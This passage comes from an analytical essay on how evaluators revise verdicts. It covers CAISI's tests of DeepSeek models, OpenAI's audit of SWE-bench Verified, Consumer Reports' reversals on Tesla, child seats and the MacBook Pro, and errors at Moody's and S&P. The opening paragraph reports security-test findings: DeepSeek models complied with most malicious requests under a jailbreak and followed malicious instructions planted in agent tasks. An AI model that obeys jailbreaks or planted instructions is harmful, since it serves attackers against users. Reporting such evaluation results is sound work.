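CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The largest differences were in security. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. Lutnick's language doesn't make these results wrong, and anyone can download the DeepSeek models and run similar attacks on them.

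Other findings went further than the evidence in the announcement. CAISI wrote in a heading that DeepSeek models cost more than comparable American ones, but the figure below it compares the best DeepSeek model with only one American model, which was 35% cheaper on average. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The announcement mentions no matching test for misleading official American narratives, so this finding shows a Chinese slant but not which models are more slanted overall.

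CAISI's next reports were more restrained. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* called the model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release in November 2025. In May 2026, NIST reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. This time CAISI explained how it had chosen the American model. It excluded those that performed much worse or cost much more per token (the unit of text that developers bill for), which left only GPT-5.4 mini.

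These reports cover newer models, so they don't correct the 2025 verdict. But they make it harder to argue that CAISI publishes only findings that favor American companies.

The finding that V4 was eight months behind is still open to dispute. DeepSeek's own tests put V4 level with models about two months old. In CAISI's results, V4 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on a science test and three mathematics contests. It lost clearly on cybersecurity, abstract reasoning and PortBench, an unpublished programming test that CAISI built. On CAISI's combined scale, Opus 4.6 had about three times V4's odds of solving a given task.

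DeepSeek may have trained on public tests, which would make the unpublished ones a better guide to its ability. Or CAISI's suite may concentrate on areas where DeepSeek is weak. CAISI says it committed to its suite before seeing the results. That would rule out picking tests because DeepSeek failed them, but CAISI could still have chosen subjects that suited American models from the start. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly, which is a good answer to a common complaint from developers.

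NIST's web page for the 2025 evaluation is marked "Updated November 20, 2025" with no description of what changed, so readers can't tell whether the edit was trivial.

### OpenAI's audit of a coding test

OpenAI's criticism of SWE-bench Verified is a useful comparison because outsiders could check much of it. The benchmark has 500 programming tasks taken from real open-source projects, and a model passes a task if its code passes the project's tests. OpenAI published this version of SWE-bench in August 2024. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), released on February 23, recommended that people stop relying on the benchmark.

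The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. It audited the 138 tasks that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark, and reported that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected working code. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no ordinary correct solution could pass any of them, a model working only from the task descriptions could score at most about 84%. Some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned, and others checked for features that it hadn't asked for, according to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’* (2026).

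OpenAI had an interest in this result, since the audited tasks were ones that its GPT-5.2 kept failing. Because the audit covered only these tasks, it could find correct code that the tests rejected but not bad code that they accepted, and the 59.4% figure does not estimate the error rate across all 500 tasks.

But OpenAI was also criticising a test it had helped to create, and it reported that GPT-5.2 was among the models that could reproduce exact solutions from their training data. More importantly, the tasks are public, so a sceptic can check whether a task and its test match. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

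OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The best models' pass rate on its public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since rechecked its own recommendation by auditing SWE-Bench Pro in a similar way.

### Which charges hold up

The best-supported charges are about disclosure or faulty test questions, which people can check against documents. It is much harder to establish whether private access inflated a particular score, because the developer or the evaluator holds most of the evidence.

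| Charge | Assessment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's high Arena score was not for the model it released | Borne out | Meta's own documentation confirmed it |
| Arena retired many models without saying so | Borne out | The paper found 205 such models, and the official list had 47 |
| Epoch told people too late about OpenAI's role | Borne out | Epoch admitted it |
| SWE-bench Verified rejects correct solutions | Borne out | The tasks and tests are public |
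| Arena favours large developers | Partly borne out | They used private testing far more, but Arena says it was open to all, and the size of the benefit is disputed |
| The US test of DeepSeek was slanted | Partly borne out | The announcement was partisan and overstated the cost result, but nothing shows that the security results were wrong |
| Testing ten private versions adds about 100 points on Arena | Unsupported | The figure comes from a simulation and conflicts with the paper's own text |
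| OpenAI's access to FrontierMath explains o3's score | Unsupported | OpenAI had the opportunity, but no public evidence shows that it used it |

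## Consumer Reports on Tesla, child car seats and the MacBook Pro

AI evaluators have short records, but Consumer Reports, a nonprofit US magazine that tests products, dates from 1936. Companies have sometimes publicly disputed its findings. It has repeatedly revised its verdicts on Tesla's cars, retracted an entire report on child car seats and reversed its judgement of Apple's MacBook Pro within three weeks.

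### What it takes to be recommended

Consumer Reports takes no advertising and, like any customer, buys the products it rates, so a manufacturer can't submit a specially tuned version, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena. Each car goes through 50 standard tests, according to Consumer Reports (2017). To be recommended, a car needs a high road-test score and average or better predicted reliability, and it has to meet safety standards.

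Consumer Reports asks its subscribers every year about the cars they own, because a few weeks on a test track is too short a time to measure reliability. The 2017 survey covered more than 640,000 vehicles. If a model is too new to have owners, the magazine predicts its reliability from the manufacturer's record and from cars that share its major parts.

A car can lose its Consumer Reports recommendation because of new survey results, without another track test. The magazine also re-evaluates products when a manufacturer changes their software, which Tesla does often.

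### Tesla, 2015 to 2019

| Date | Verdict | Cause of revision |
|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | Road-test score of the Model S P85D goes from 103 to 100 | Method change |
| October 2015 | Model S loses its recommendation | Mostly an evidence update |
| 2017 | Model S loses two points, then regains some | Product change both times |
| October 2017 | Model 3 gets an "average" reliability forecast | None, as this was a first verdict |
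| May 2018 | Model 3 gains a recommendation nine days after a refusal | Product change |
| February 2019 | Model 3 loses its recommendation | Evidence update |

The P85D, a very fast version of Tesla's Model S, scored 103 on a scale that stops at 100. Consumer Reports (2015) changed its scoring to fit the car and stated that no other car's score had changed. The new rule gave the P85D less credit for acceleration and efficiency, where the Model S already led, according to WTVR's *Tesla’s Model S P85D just broke Consumer Reports’ ratings system* (2015). Changing a rule after seeing a result is normally suspicious, because a tester could pick the rule that gives the result it wants. This change took three points off a car that came first either way, and the magazine disclosed it in the review.

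Tesla welcomed the score, but Holman Jenkins, a Wall Street Journal columnist who often criticised subsidies for electric cars, accused the magazine of bias. He wrote that it had "prostituted" itself for a car that government policy favoured. *A rave review for Tesla is under attack* (Levin, 2015) reports that he also objected to the magazine making this review free when it normally reserved reviews for subscribers. The magazine answered that the car's technology would probably spread to cheaper models and so deserved wide attention. Jenkins's complaints were about politics and access, and gave no reason to think the score was wrong.

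In October the magazine received about 1,400 survey responses from Model S owners, who described faulty motors, leaking sunroofs and door handles that didn't work. It lowered its reliability forecast from average to worse than average, so the car lost its recommendation. Fortune reported that Tesla's shares fell 9%. The two verdicts were compatible, because the August review, which rated the Model S the best car the magazine had ever driven, had warned readers that its score left reliability out.

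Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that the survey included many early cars and that Tesla had already fixed the problems in new ones, according to Digital Trends (2015). Early cars do explain some of the results. The full article, reposted as Michigan Internet Marketing Club's *Tesla Reliability Doesn’t Match Its High Performance* (2015), mentions that complaints about the drive system had increased as 2013 cars aged. But owners also reported more trouble with the climate control, steering and suspension of 2015 cars than owners of 2014 cars had a year earlier. Old cars can't account for that, so Consumer Reports revised its verdict partly because the product had got worse.

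Musk did not dispute the rest of the survey. On the same day he tweeted that Tesla had the top rating for service and that 97% of owners expected to buy another Tesla.

### The forecast for a car nobody had tested

In 2017 Consumer Reports took two points off the Model S because newer versions lacked automatic emergency braking, which Tesla had promised as standard. It restored some of them after Tesla added the feature by software update. A bigger dispute followed that October, when Consumer Reports (2017) predicted average reliability for the new Model 3. The magazine hadn't driven the car and admitted that it had no data from Model 3 owners. It based the prediction on the Model S, which shares much of the Model 3's technology and which owners had just rated above average for the first time.

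Tesla answered within a day that the forecast lacked "basic scientific integrity" and that the magazine's car reporting was "consistently inaccurate and misleading to consumers". Morris (2017) noted in *Tesla’s Reaction to an ‘Average’ Rating for the Model 3* that Tesla's press page still featured the magazine's praise at least six times. Consumer Reports replied that Tesla was confusing its reliability forecasts with its road tests, and that "average" was generally good for a car's first year.

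Tesla was partly right. A forecast about an untested car is weak evidence, and a reader who saw only the word "average" might have assumed that someone had examined the car. But driving it for a few weeks wouldn't have revealed much about its reliability either. Judging by what owners reported 16 months later, the forecast wasn't too harsh.

### Nineteen feet

In May 2018 Consumer Reports refused to recommend the Model 3, mainly because of its brakes. The car took 152 feet to stop from 60 mph, about seven feet more than a Ford F-150 pickup. Tesla told the magazine that its own tests averaged 133 feet with the same tires, and pointed out that temperature, road surface and brake condition all affect the result (Olsen, 2018, *Tesla Model 3 Falls Short of a Consumer Report Recommendation*).

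Musk called the verdict "very strange". According to Green Car Reports, Consumer Reports' car stopped in 131 feet on the first attempt, close to Tesla's figure, but the testers never managed to repeat it. They were following an industry procedure that calls for several stops, and the later ones were much longer. Musk said that Tesla's fix should save about 20 feet "for repeated heavy braking events". So the brakes probably matched Tesla's figure when they were fresh and Consumer Reports' figure after hard use.

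Musk spoke at length with the magazine's director of auto testing, and Tesla began sending new braking software to its cars on May 25. The magazine retested the same car and measured 133 feet. On May 30 it recommended the Model 3. The gain of 19 feet is larger than it may sound. If both cars brake evenly, one that needs 152 feet is still moving at

60 × √(1 − 133/152) ≈ 21 mph

when it passes the point where the other has stopped.

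Consumer Reports said the update had not fixed the stiff ride, the uncomfortable rear seat or the awkward touch-screen controls. The braking was now typical of the class, though Musk had promised it would be the best. Musk claimed that newer cars had a better ride and less noise, so the magazine rented one from Tesla to check, but kept it out of formal testing because it scores only cars it has bought. It also put a dated notice at the top of its May article on the planned fix, with a link to the new verdict, so readers of Consumer Reports (2018) can still see the 152-foot result and what replaced it.

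After the reversal, Musk thanked the magazine for its "high quality critical feedback", and Tesla's shares rose about 3%, according to Korosec's *Consumer Reports Reverses Its Decision on Tesla Model 3* (2018).

In February 2019, Consumer Reports withdrew its recommendation of the Model 3 again because owners had reported loose trim and defects in the glass. The car had topped the magazine's list of satisfying cars a month before. Tesla said it had already made significant improvements and had led the owner satisfaction survey every year since 2013, according to *Tesla Model 3 Loses Consumer Reports’ Recommendation Over Reliability Concerns* (Newcomb, 2019). The 2018 brake retest was still valid because the new decision didn't concern the brakes.

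Tesla's harshest attack on the magazine's honesty was therefore a response to a first verdict, as Jenkins's had been. When the magazine withdrew recommendations in 2015 and 2019, Tesla said it had already dealt with the problems in the data. That claim is much easier to test, because the next survey will include the newer cars.

### The child-seat retraction

Consumer Reports revised its Tesla verdicts because the cars had changed or owners had learned more about them, but its verdict on child seats had been wrong. On January 4, 2007, it announced that 10 of the 12 infant car seats it had crash-tested gave poor protection. Some had flown off their bases, and one test dummy had landed 30 feet away. KPBS's *'Consumer Reports' Retracts Car-Seat Critique* (2007) reported that the article ran under the headline "What if this Were Your Child?" The magazine also urged a recall of two models, including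 the Evenflo Discovery, which it said had failed even the standard federal test, a frontal crash at 30 mph.

Carmakers' cars already went through a government side-impact test at 38 mph, and the magazine wanted to know how child seats would do in the same crash. It hired an outside laboratory, which strapped each seat to a sled and accelerated it sideways to imitate a car that another vehicle had hit. The laboratory used 38 mph as the speed of the *struck* car. In a real collision, the struck car moves off much more slowly than that. If two cars of equal weight collide and move on together, momentum is conserved:

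m × 38 = 2m × u, so u = 19 mph.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2007) reported that the sled should have moved at 18 or 19 mph. To push a stationary car to 38 mph, another car would have to hit it at about 76 mph, which fits the regulators' estimate of 70 to 80 mph. The sled was moving at twice the proper speed, so it had four times the energy.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, exposed the mistake by running the test itself at the intended speed. The seats stayed in their bases. The agency sent the magazine its information on a Tuesday night and Wednesday morning. On Thursday, January 18, Consumer Reports (2007) withdrew the whole article, two weeks after publishing it. The magazine had not yet confirmed the error and said only that the new information raised a question about the test speed. It asked readers to suspend judgement on individual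 seats and reminded them that any seat was safer than none.

The withdrawal was quick and rightly cautious, since parents were choosing seats in the meantime. If the data had turned out to be sound, the magazine could have republished the article. The magazine's president then apologised by letter and email to nearly six million subscribers. Consumerist described the withdrawal as the magazine's first retraction of an article, though the magazine had corrected smaller errors before, including one the previous year about how fast hybrid cars lose value.

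### What the inquiry found

The magazine asked two outsiders to investigate: Kennerly Digges, a former head of vehicle safety research at NHTSA, and Brian O'Neill, a former president of the insurers' crash-testing institute. They read internal documents and interviewed staff at the magazine, the laboratory and NHTSA. The magazine announced the results on March 20, two months after the retraction, and The Auto Channel reprinted the announcement as *Consumer Reports Strengthens its Policies* (2007).

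The investigators traced the error to a misunderstanding with the laboratory, which lasted through the whole project because the magazine had designed a difficult new test with little expert advice. The magazine had long limited its contact with government and industry to keep its verdicts independent and trustworthy, and this policy helped produce its worst verdict. AI evaluators face a similar problem, since the people who could spot a flaw in a new test often work for the developers.

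*Consumer Reports* promised to consult outside experts on complex new tests and to tell readers whenever it used an outside laboratory. It would also repeat tests at a second laboratory if necessary and look harder at results that were unusual or conflicted with real-world data. Its president, Jim Guest, would personally approve any report that called a product "Not Acceptable". But Guest told Fitzgerald (2007), in *Consumer Reports vows to do better*, that manufacturers would not see final test procedures or results in advance. The magazine could ask experts whether a test sled should move at 38 mph without letting them influence which seats passed.

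Rechecking only surprising results can introduce bias, but when 10 of 12 legally approved seats failed, extra checking was the right response.

Consumer Reports kept one reform for less than five years. In January 2012, Guest (2012) told readers in *From our president* that because the magazine's quality control had improved, it would now name outside laboratories only when it thought this gave important context. Guest did at least mention the old promise and the reason for it.

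### The seat that was recalled anyway

The magazine never replaced the retracted side-impact results. It retested the seats only in the 30-mph frontal crash that federal law required, and all of them passed, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *Evenflo Discovery Recalled One Year After Consumers Union Urges Its Removal*. It had dropped its demand for an Evenflo recall when it withdrew the article in January, according to CNNMoney's *One million Evenflo car seats recalled* (2008). In March it explained that regulators had disputed how it had judged the seat.

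In February 2008 Evenflo recalled about a million Discovery seats. NHTSA had tested the seat in side crashes at the proper speed in four different cars, and it came off its base every time. Evenflo (2008) told owners that the seat met all government standards and offered a free fastener to hold it in place. The consultancy credits Consumer Reports with prompting NHTSA's tests, which began a month after the retraction, but NHTSA denied this.

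The magazine had been right to worry about the Discovery, but its side-impact tests didn't support that worry, so it was still right to retract them. As of January 18, the magazine knew only that it couldn't say how well the seats protected children in a 38-mph side crash, though readers can easily take a retraction to mean that the opposite verdict is true.

Consumer Reports returned to child car seats in 2014 with a new test, this time of frontal crashes at 35 mph. The test used a more realistic seat bench and added a surface to imitate the back of the front seat (Consumer Reports, 2014).

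### The MacBook Pro's battery

In December 2016 Consumer Reports declined to recommend Apple's new MacBook Pro laptops, the first MacBooks to miss out. The problem was how much their battery life varied. Fortune (2016) gave the magazine's results, and the retest followed in January:

| Model | December runs | January average |
|---|---|---|
| 13-inch with Touch Bar | 16, 12.75 and 3.75 hours | 15.75 hours |
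| 13-inch without Touch Bar | 19.5 and 4.5 hours | 18.75 hours |
| 15-inch | From 8 to 18.5 hours | 17.25 hours |

A laptop's battery results normally vary by less than 5%, but the MacBook Pro's varied so much that Consumer Reports considered an average meaningless and scored each machine on its lowest result, MacRumors (2016) reported. The choice mattered a great deal because the three runs of the 13-inch Touch Bar model average 10.8 hours, slightly more than the 10 hours Apple advertised. But a laptop that might die in less than four hours isn't equivalent to one that always lasts nearly 11, and the magazine published the individual runs along with the score.

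Consumer Reports also published a clue to the cause. After the official tests, it ran each laptop twice more with Google's Chrome browser instead of Apple's Safari, and the battery lasted well on all six runs, according to its article as quoted in *Consumer Reports on the New MacBook Pro’s Battery Life* (2016).

Apple's marketing chief, Phil Schiller, tweeted that the results didn't match Apple's lab tests or field data. Apple then worked with the magazine and found a fault in how Safari reloaded icons, which appeared when the testers switched off the browser's cache, the local store of pages already visited. Pressman (2017) reported in *Obscure Software Bug Caused Consumer Reports MacBook Battery Problem* that Apple announced a fix on January 10, but also complained that customers don't use that setting and that the test "does not reflect real-world usage".

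The magazine defended the setting because it gives consistent results across many laptops and makes the battery work harder. It kept its procedure, installed the fix and reran the tests. Two days after Apple's announcement, it recommended all three machines. AppleInsider's *Consumer Reports now recommends MacBook Pro after Apple software fix* called this "a bit of backpedaling".

The magazine revised its verdict because the product's software had changed, while the test stayed the same. But Apple's complaint has some merit. Although the magazine had found a real fault, it agreed that the fault didn't appear with the cache switched on, so its December score exaggerated how much the fault would matter to most buyers. It is less clear what caused the short battery life that some owners had complained about online, and the magazine admitted that Apple's fix might not help them.

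The new verdict also had a weakness, because Consumer Reports (2017) had tested a trial version of the software, which most owners would not receive for several weeks. The article named the exact version and explained how to get it, so a careful reader could tell that the recommendation didn't yet apply to an ordinary MacBook.

### Did people keep trusting the magazine?

The best evidence comes from the retraction of the car-seat article. *Lessons from an "Oops" at Consumer Reports* (2011), by Uri Simonsohn of the Wharton business school, analysed 5,471 online car-seat auctions from before, during and after the two weeks when the ratings stood. Because the test was faulty, the new ratings had little to do with what buyers already believed, so changes in price were probably due to the magazine.

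Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own publication, reports that prices moved by about three percentage points for every place a seat gained or lost in the ranking, or 12% for a typical move of four places. After the retraction, prices returned almost immediately to their earlier levels, except for the Evenflo seat, whose reported failure in the 30-mph test had nothing to do with the sled's speed. Buyers seem to have ignored the bad data and kept relying on the rest, contrary to the findings of many laboratory experiments.

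It helped that local newspapers ran 118 stories about the retraction, compared with 51 about the original findings. Most corrections get far less attention than the mistake. Parents also had a strong reason to get the facts right. Even so, Knowledge at Wharton wrongly says that NHTSA, which caught the error, ran the faulty tests.

Simonsohn's study shows that buyers believed the magazine when it said it had been wrong, but not whether they trusted its next rating as much as before. The magazine wrote that the withdrawal "shook the confidence of the public and safety experts", in a passage Agent009 reposted in *Consumer Reports Explains How Car Seat Tests Went Wrong*.

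Subscription figures suggest that any damage from the retraction was limited. The magazine had nearly six million subscribers in 2007 and claimed eight million for the magazine and website in 2015. But online subscriptions were growing in those years, and the total might have grown faster without the retraction. Guest wrote in 2012 that more than 80% of American adults had heard of Consumer Reports, but that figure doesn't show how many trusted it.

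Tesla's share price is another indirect sign. It fell after the magazine withdrew recommendations in 2015 and 2019 and rose after the reversal in 2018, so investors apparently still expected the verdicts to affect sales. They may not have thought the verdicts were accurate, though, and other news can move a share price on the same day.

A decline in the magazine's influence would not prove that its reversals were to blame, either. An executive at a Detroit carmaker told Levin in 2015 that Consumer Reports still mattered but that buyers now had many other sources of information. To isolate the effect of a reversal, researchers would have had to ask the same people how much they trusted the magazine before and after it, and compare their answers with those of people who never heard about it.

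## Credit ratings: Moody's hidden model error and S&P's 2011 downgrade

Credit rating agencies are usually paid by the borrower or the bank that sells its debt, whereas Consumer Reports takes no money from the companies whose products it tests. In 2007 a committee at the rating agency Moody's discovered that some of the agency's ratings were wrong and chose to leave them in place.

### Grades, outlooks and watches

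A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. S&P's grades run from AAA down through AA, A, BBB, BB, B and CCC, with plus and minus versions of most of them. Moody's uses a similar scale, written Aaa, Aa1, Aa2 and so on. Each step is called a notch, and grades of BBB- (Moody's Baa3) or better are called "investment grade". Some investors aren't allowed to hold anything lower, so a downgrade below investment grade can force them to sell. The grades correspond roughly to chances of default. In the historical S&P figures listed in *Avoiding the rating bounce* (Löffler, 2002), 0.22% of BBB borrowers defaulted within a year, compared with 8.38% of B borrowers and 21.94% of CCC borrowers.

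Agencies can warn readers before they change a grade. An *outlook* shows which way a rating may move, often over the next year or two. A *watch*, or review, means the agency is re-examining the rating now, usually because of a specific event such as a merger or a vote. S&P used both before it downgraded the United States in 2011. It set a negative outlook on April 18, put the rating on watch on July 14 and lowered it on August 5. S&P had therefore been signalling doubt for almost four months while the grade was still AAA.

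Putting a rating on watch is less candid than it may seem. Löffler points out that the agencies describe a watch as a response to events that might change a borrower's credit quality. They don't use it to tell readers that the quality has already changed and the rating is out of date.

### The error Moody's kept quiet

In the summer of 2006 Moody's began working out how to rate a new kind of debt, the constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO). The issuer sold insurance against defaults by the companies in a large index and used leverage to multiply its gains and losses. It kept the noteholders' money in assets it could sell quickly to pay claims. Noteholders were to receive two percentage points more than a standard interest rate for ten years. In September Moody's rated the first notes Aaa, its highest grade, and by the end of the year it had rated notes from twelve CPDO issuers.

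In January 2007 an investment bank's model gave different results from Moody's. An analyst in New York looked into the difference and found a coding error that had raised Moody's output by 1.5 to 3.5 notches for eleven of the twelve issuers. SEC (2010), the US securities regulator's report on the affair, puts the face value of the affected notes at just under $1 billion. If the ratings had followed the corrected output, an Aaa note would have been rated between Aa1 and A1, still well within investment grade.

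On January 24 a member of a Moody's rating committee in Europe emailed the chair to suggest gentler assumptions that would keep the effect on ratings small, rather than allow "the possibility of a hint that the model has a bug". Moody's fixed the code on February 12 but didn't change the ratings. On April 27 the committee voted against downgrading the notes. The notes were generally performing well, so the committee couldn't have justified a downgrade without announcing the error.

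The SEC lists three improper reasons for the vote against a downgrade: the European media were already criticising another Moody's method, a downgrade could hurt investors who had relied on the ratings, and it would support a competitor's criticism of Moody's CPDO ratings. Moody's own rules required committees to ignore all such effects. The concern for investors was also selective, because leaving the ratings alone protected people who already owned the notes at the expense of anyone who bought from them.

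In January 2008 the committee began to downgrade the notes after all, citing recent movements in the market. Moody's owed its readers a correction but presented the downgrades as a response to new evidence. This explanation was believable because market conditions had changed, and the SEC said it "effectively concealed" the earlier decision.

The Financial Times exposed the error on May 20, 2008, using internal Moody's documents. On July 1, Moody's admitted that some committee members had considered "factors inappropriate to the rating process". It later dismissed three managers.

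### What disclosure would have cost

If Moody's had disclosed the error in early 2007, it would have had to admit that it had based eleven ratings of a new product on faulty code. It would probably have had to lower them by a few notches, and its competitor would have welcomed the news. Some investors would have lost money. But the oldest rating was about four months old, and the mistake was honest.

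Concealing the error turned it into misconduct. *Can Market Discipline Work in the Case of Rating Agencies?* (Löffler, 2011) reports that Moody's lost 15% of its market value, or $1.7 billion, on May 21, 2008, the day after the article. That is more than the face value of all the affected notes. The cover-up can't account for the whole loss, since an admission in 2007 would also have lowered the share price, and by 2008 investors had far more reason to distrust ratings of complex debt. Even so, by hiding the error, the committee had turned a limited embarrassment into a much larger one that it could no longer control.

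Fortune's *SEC drops Moody's fraud case* (2010) reports that SEC staff had recommended a civil case against Moody's rating business, and that Moody's disclosure of this shook the market. The SEC decided against a fraud case because it wasn't sure its powers covered a committee that met in France and Britain. It concluded that the committee's members had believed they could break the rules undetected.

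METR's curve-fitting mistake also made results look too good, and METR announced it even though its record figure fell by a sixth.

### S&P's $2 trillion discrepancy

In 2011 the US Treasury accused S&P of almost the opposite fault, correcting a number but keeping the verdict it was supposed to support.

Congress had just passed the Budget Control Act, which limited federal spending. On Friday, August 5, S&P gave the Treasury a draft announcement that it was lowering the country's rating from AAA to AA+, partly because the act saved too little. That afternoon Treasury officials pointed out that the draft overstated future deficits by about $2 trillion over ten years. S&P changed its figures and published the downgrade later the same day.

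John Bellows, a Treasury official, explained the discrepancy in a post that ENEWSPF's *Just the Facts* (2011) reprinted. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had estimated that the act would save $2.1 trillion. Its estimate used a baseline in which discretionary spending, the part that Congress sets each year, grew with inflation at about 2.5% a year. S&P subtracted the same $2.1 trillion from a higher baseline, in which that spending grew with the economy at just under 5% a year.

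For example, suppose a government spends $100 billion this year. After ten years, annual spending would be $128 billion at 2.5% growth and $163 billion at 5%. If a law limits that year's spending to $120 billion, it saves $8 billion compared with the first figure and $43 billion compared with the second. Subtracting the $8 billion from the $163 billion gives $155 billion, which is $35 billion more than the law allows.

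S&P denied making an error and called the revision a change of assumption. Economics One's *Treasury Versus S&P on the Downgrade* (2011) likewise argued that it was "not a math error", while the Tax Policy Center, a budget research group, called it a $2 trillion error. S&P's description is too generous. Either growth rate is a possible assumption, but the CBO's savings estimate makes sense only with the CBO's own baseline. S&P's head of sovereign ratings, John Chambers, told CNN that S&P agreed with the Treasury about the baseline, according to Inquirer's *US lays out argument against S&P downgrade*.

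### Did the correction matter to the rating?

Standard & Poor's (2011) defended itself the next day by saying that it bases ratings mainly on the next three to five years. The correction lowered projected debt by $2 trillion for 2021 but by only $272 billion for 2015. S&P therefore said the change "had no impact on the rating decision".

The downgrade report itself, Standard & Poor's' *United States of America Long-Term Rating Lowered To 'AA+' On Political Risks* (2011), provides a way to check this, because S&P set out which levels of debt it considered consistent with which ratings. The table gives government debt as a share of the economy:

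| Projection | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| With the original assumption | 81% | 93% |
| Published main scenario: AA+, negative outlook | 79% | 85% |
| Published better scenario: AA+, stable outlook | 77% | 78% |
| Published worse scenario: possible cut to AA | 90% | 101% |

The 2015 figures support S&P, because the original figure is only two points above the main scenario, while the worse scenario is 11 points above the main one. For 2021, the original figure is halfway between the main scenario and the worse one, which might justify another downgrade. It is therefore hard to accept that the correction was insignificant over ten years. The correction also halved the expected rise in debt between 2015 and 2021, from 12 points to six. S&P had named the path of the debt as one of its main concerns, but said the correction hadn't "meaningfully affected" it.

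The better scenario also supports S&P's decision, because even with debt at 78% in 2021, S&P expected only to stabilise the rating at AA+, not to restore AAA. By that standard, removing the $2 trillion couldn't have saved the AAA rating. But S&P published these scenarios after it knew about the mistake, so a sceptic could suspect that it had fitted them to the decision, and a standard published in July would have been more convincing.

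Bellows also charged that S&P had removed a prominent economic argument from the draft and replaced its main reason with a political one. The final report devotes a lot of space to the fight over the debt ceiling, the legal limit on federal borrowing, and to S&P's loss of confidence in American policymaking. But it also cites rising debt, and S&P had set its negative outlook in April, long before the faulty draft. The political argument was also reasonable, since politicians had just used the threat of default to bargain.

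S&P's defence therefore mostly holds for the rating but not for its handling of the mistake. The final report doesn't mention the original projection, and S&P publicly acknowledged the change only on Saturday morning, after publishing the downgrade. Bellows complained that S&P hadn't taken even one more day to reconsider. An extra day might not have changed the rating, but it would have made S&P's claim to have reconsidered much easier to believe. Readers also had reason to doubt that AA+ was the only sensible verdict, since ICI (2011), the investment funds' industry body, noted that Moody's and the third large agency, Fitch, had both reaffirmed their top ratings.

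### Why agencies revise slowly

More often, critics accuse agencies of revising too late. Some of the delay is deliberate. Moody's has said that it changes a rating only when it is unlikely to reverse the change soon, because market participants want stable ratings. Löffler's paper on the "rating bounce", published in a journal in 2005, calculates how much information ratings can lose under this policy.

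Löffler treats credit quality as a number that drifts at random, with a standard deviation of 1 over a year. Each grade covers a range of 0.908, which gives a borrower in the middle a 35% chance of still being in the same grade a year later. When a borrower's quality crosses into the next grade, it usually crosses by only a little, so the chance that it will be back on the other side a year later is close to 50%. An agency that accepts only a 20% chance has to wait until quality has passed the boundary by

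−Φ⁻¹(0.20) × √1 = 0.842,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution and the 1 under the root is the time horizon in years.

A borrower in the middle of its grade is 0.454 above the lower boundary. An agency that followed credit quality exactly would downgrade it after a fall of 0.454, but the cautious agency waits for a fall of 0.454 + 0.842 = 1.296, nearly three times as far. A fall of 1.362 would take the borrower to the bottom of the next grade, so it gets a one-notch downgrade when it is almost weak enough for two.

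Löffler also simulated a milder policy, which accepts a 20% chance of reversal within six months. A typical BB borrower started with a 0.94% chance of default within a year. By the month before its downgrade, that chance had risen to 1.30% under the cautious policy, compared with 1.04% if the agency didn't wait. An agency that checked borrowers only twice a year but then followed their quality exactly did better than the cautious one, at 1.16%.

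The policy also makes a second downgrade more likely after the first, because a borrower that has just lost a notch is already close to losing the next. Löffler's model produces such a series without favouritism, though he can't prove that this is what happens at real agencies. Critics can still easily read the series as an agency breaking bad news gently to a paying customer. Reviews also cost money, and *Why They Keep Missing*, a study of country ratings, finds evidence that agencies ration their attention when they decide which countries to reassess.

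Agencies have a financial reason to fear reversals. Löffler's 2011 paper examined 90 days between 1998 and 2010 on which Moody's reversed a rating change from the previous three months. After adjusting for market movements, Moody's shares fell by about 0.4% on average on those days. Most of the effect came from 26 days on which the reversal involved a country, a Fortune 500 company or several borrowers at once. Before the subprime crisis, Moody's shares showed no clear reaction when a borrower it had recently rated investment grade defaulted. Shareholders seem to have penalized Moody's more reliably for visible reversals than for serious rating mistakes.

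Cooper's *Berating raters* describes how critics attacked the rating agencies in 2001 and 2002 for reacting too slowly to companies such as Enron, and then for overcompensating by reacting too fast. Löffler suggests that agencies either publish how far a borrower must cross a grade boundary before they change its rating, or give a continuous score instead of a grade. The AI Safety Index already prints a score beside each letter grade.

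### The mass downgrades of 2007 and 2008

Rating agencies had given high ratings to securities backed by risky American mortgages, including collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which often bundled other such securities. In July 2007 Moody's and S&P downgraded hundreds of these securities. A Senate investigation later called the downgrades "the most immediate trigger to the financial crisis", according to AFR (2011), a coalition that campaigns for financial reform.

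A single downgrade gave investors information about one security, but hundreds at once suggested that the rating method was wrong and that similar securities might also be downgraded. The defaults that followed justified these doubts. Löffler reports that an average of 0.02% of investment-grade structured products, which include these securities, defaulted each year from 1981 to 2006. In 2008 the rate was 1.03%, about fifty times as high.

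Calling the downgrades a "trigger" can mislead, because they didn't make the mortgages bad. Earlier revisions would still have caused losses, but they would have spread out the bad news and could have warned investors before they bought more of the same debt. The failure was also too large to be explained by a reluctance to reverse ratings alone. The original ratings were far too high, which Löffler attributes to conflicts of interest, calculation errors and risks the agencies had ignored. Slow revision then let the mistakes accumulate.

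### The legal duty to disclose errors

After the crisis, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed requiring rating agencies to announce significant errors in their methods. S&P objected in a letter dated August 8, 2011, three days after it downgraded the United States. It argued that if the SEC defined "significant error", the government would be substituting its judgement for that of the rating agency. According to Insurance Journal's *S&P Balks at SEC Proposal to Disclose Rating Errors* (2011), S&P was the only one of the three big agencies to raise major concerns about the proposal. Barbara Roper of the Consumer Federation of America replied that the agencies had "an error denial policy".

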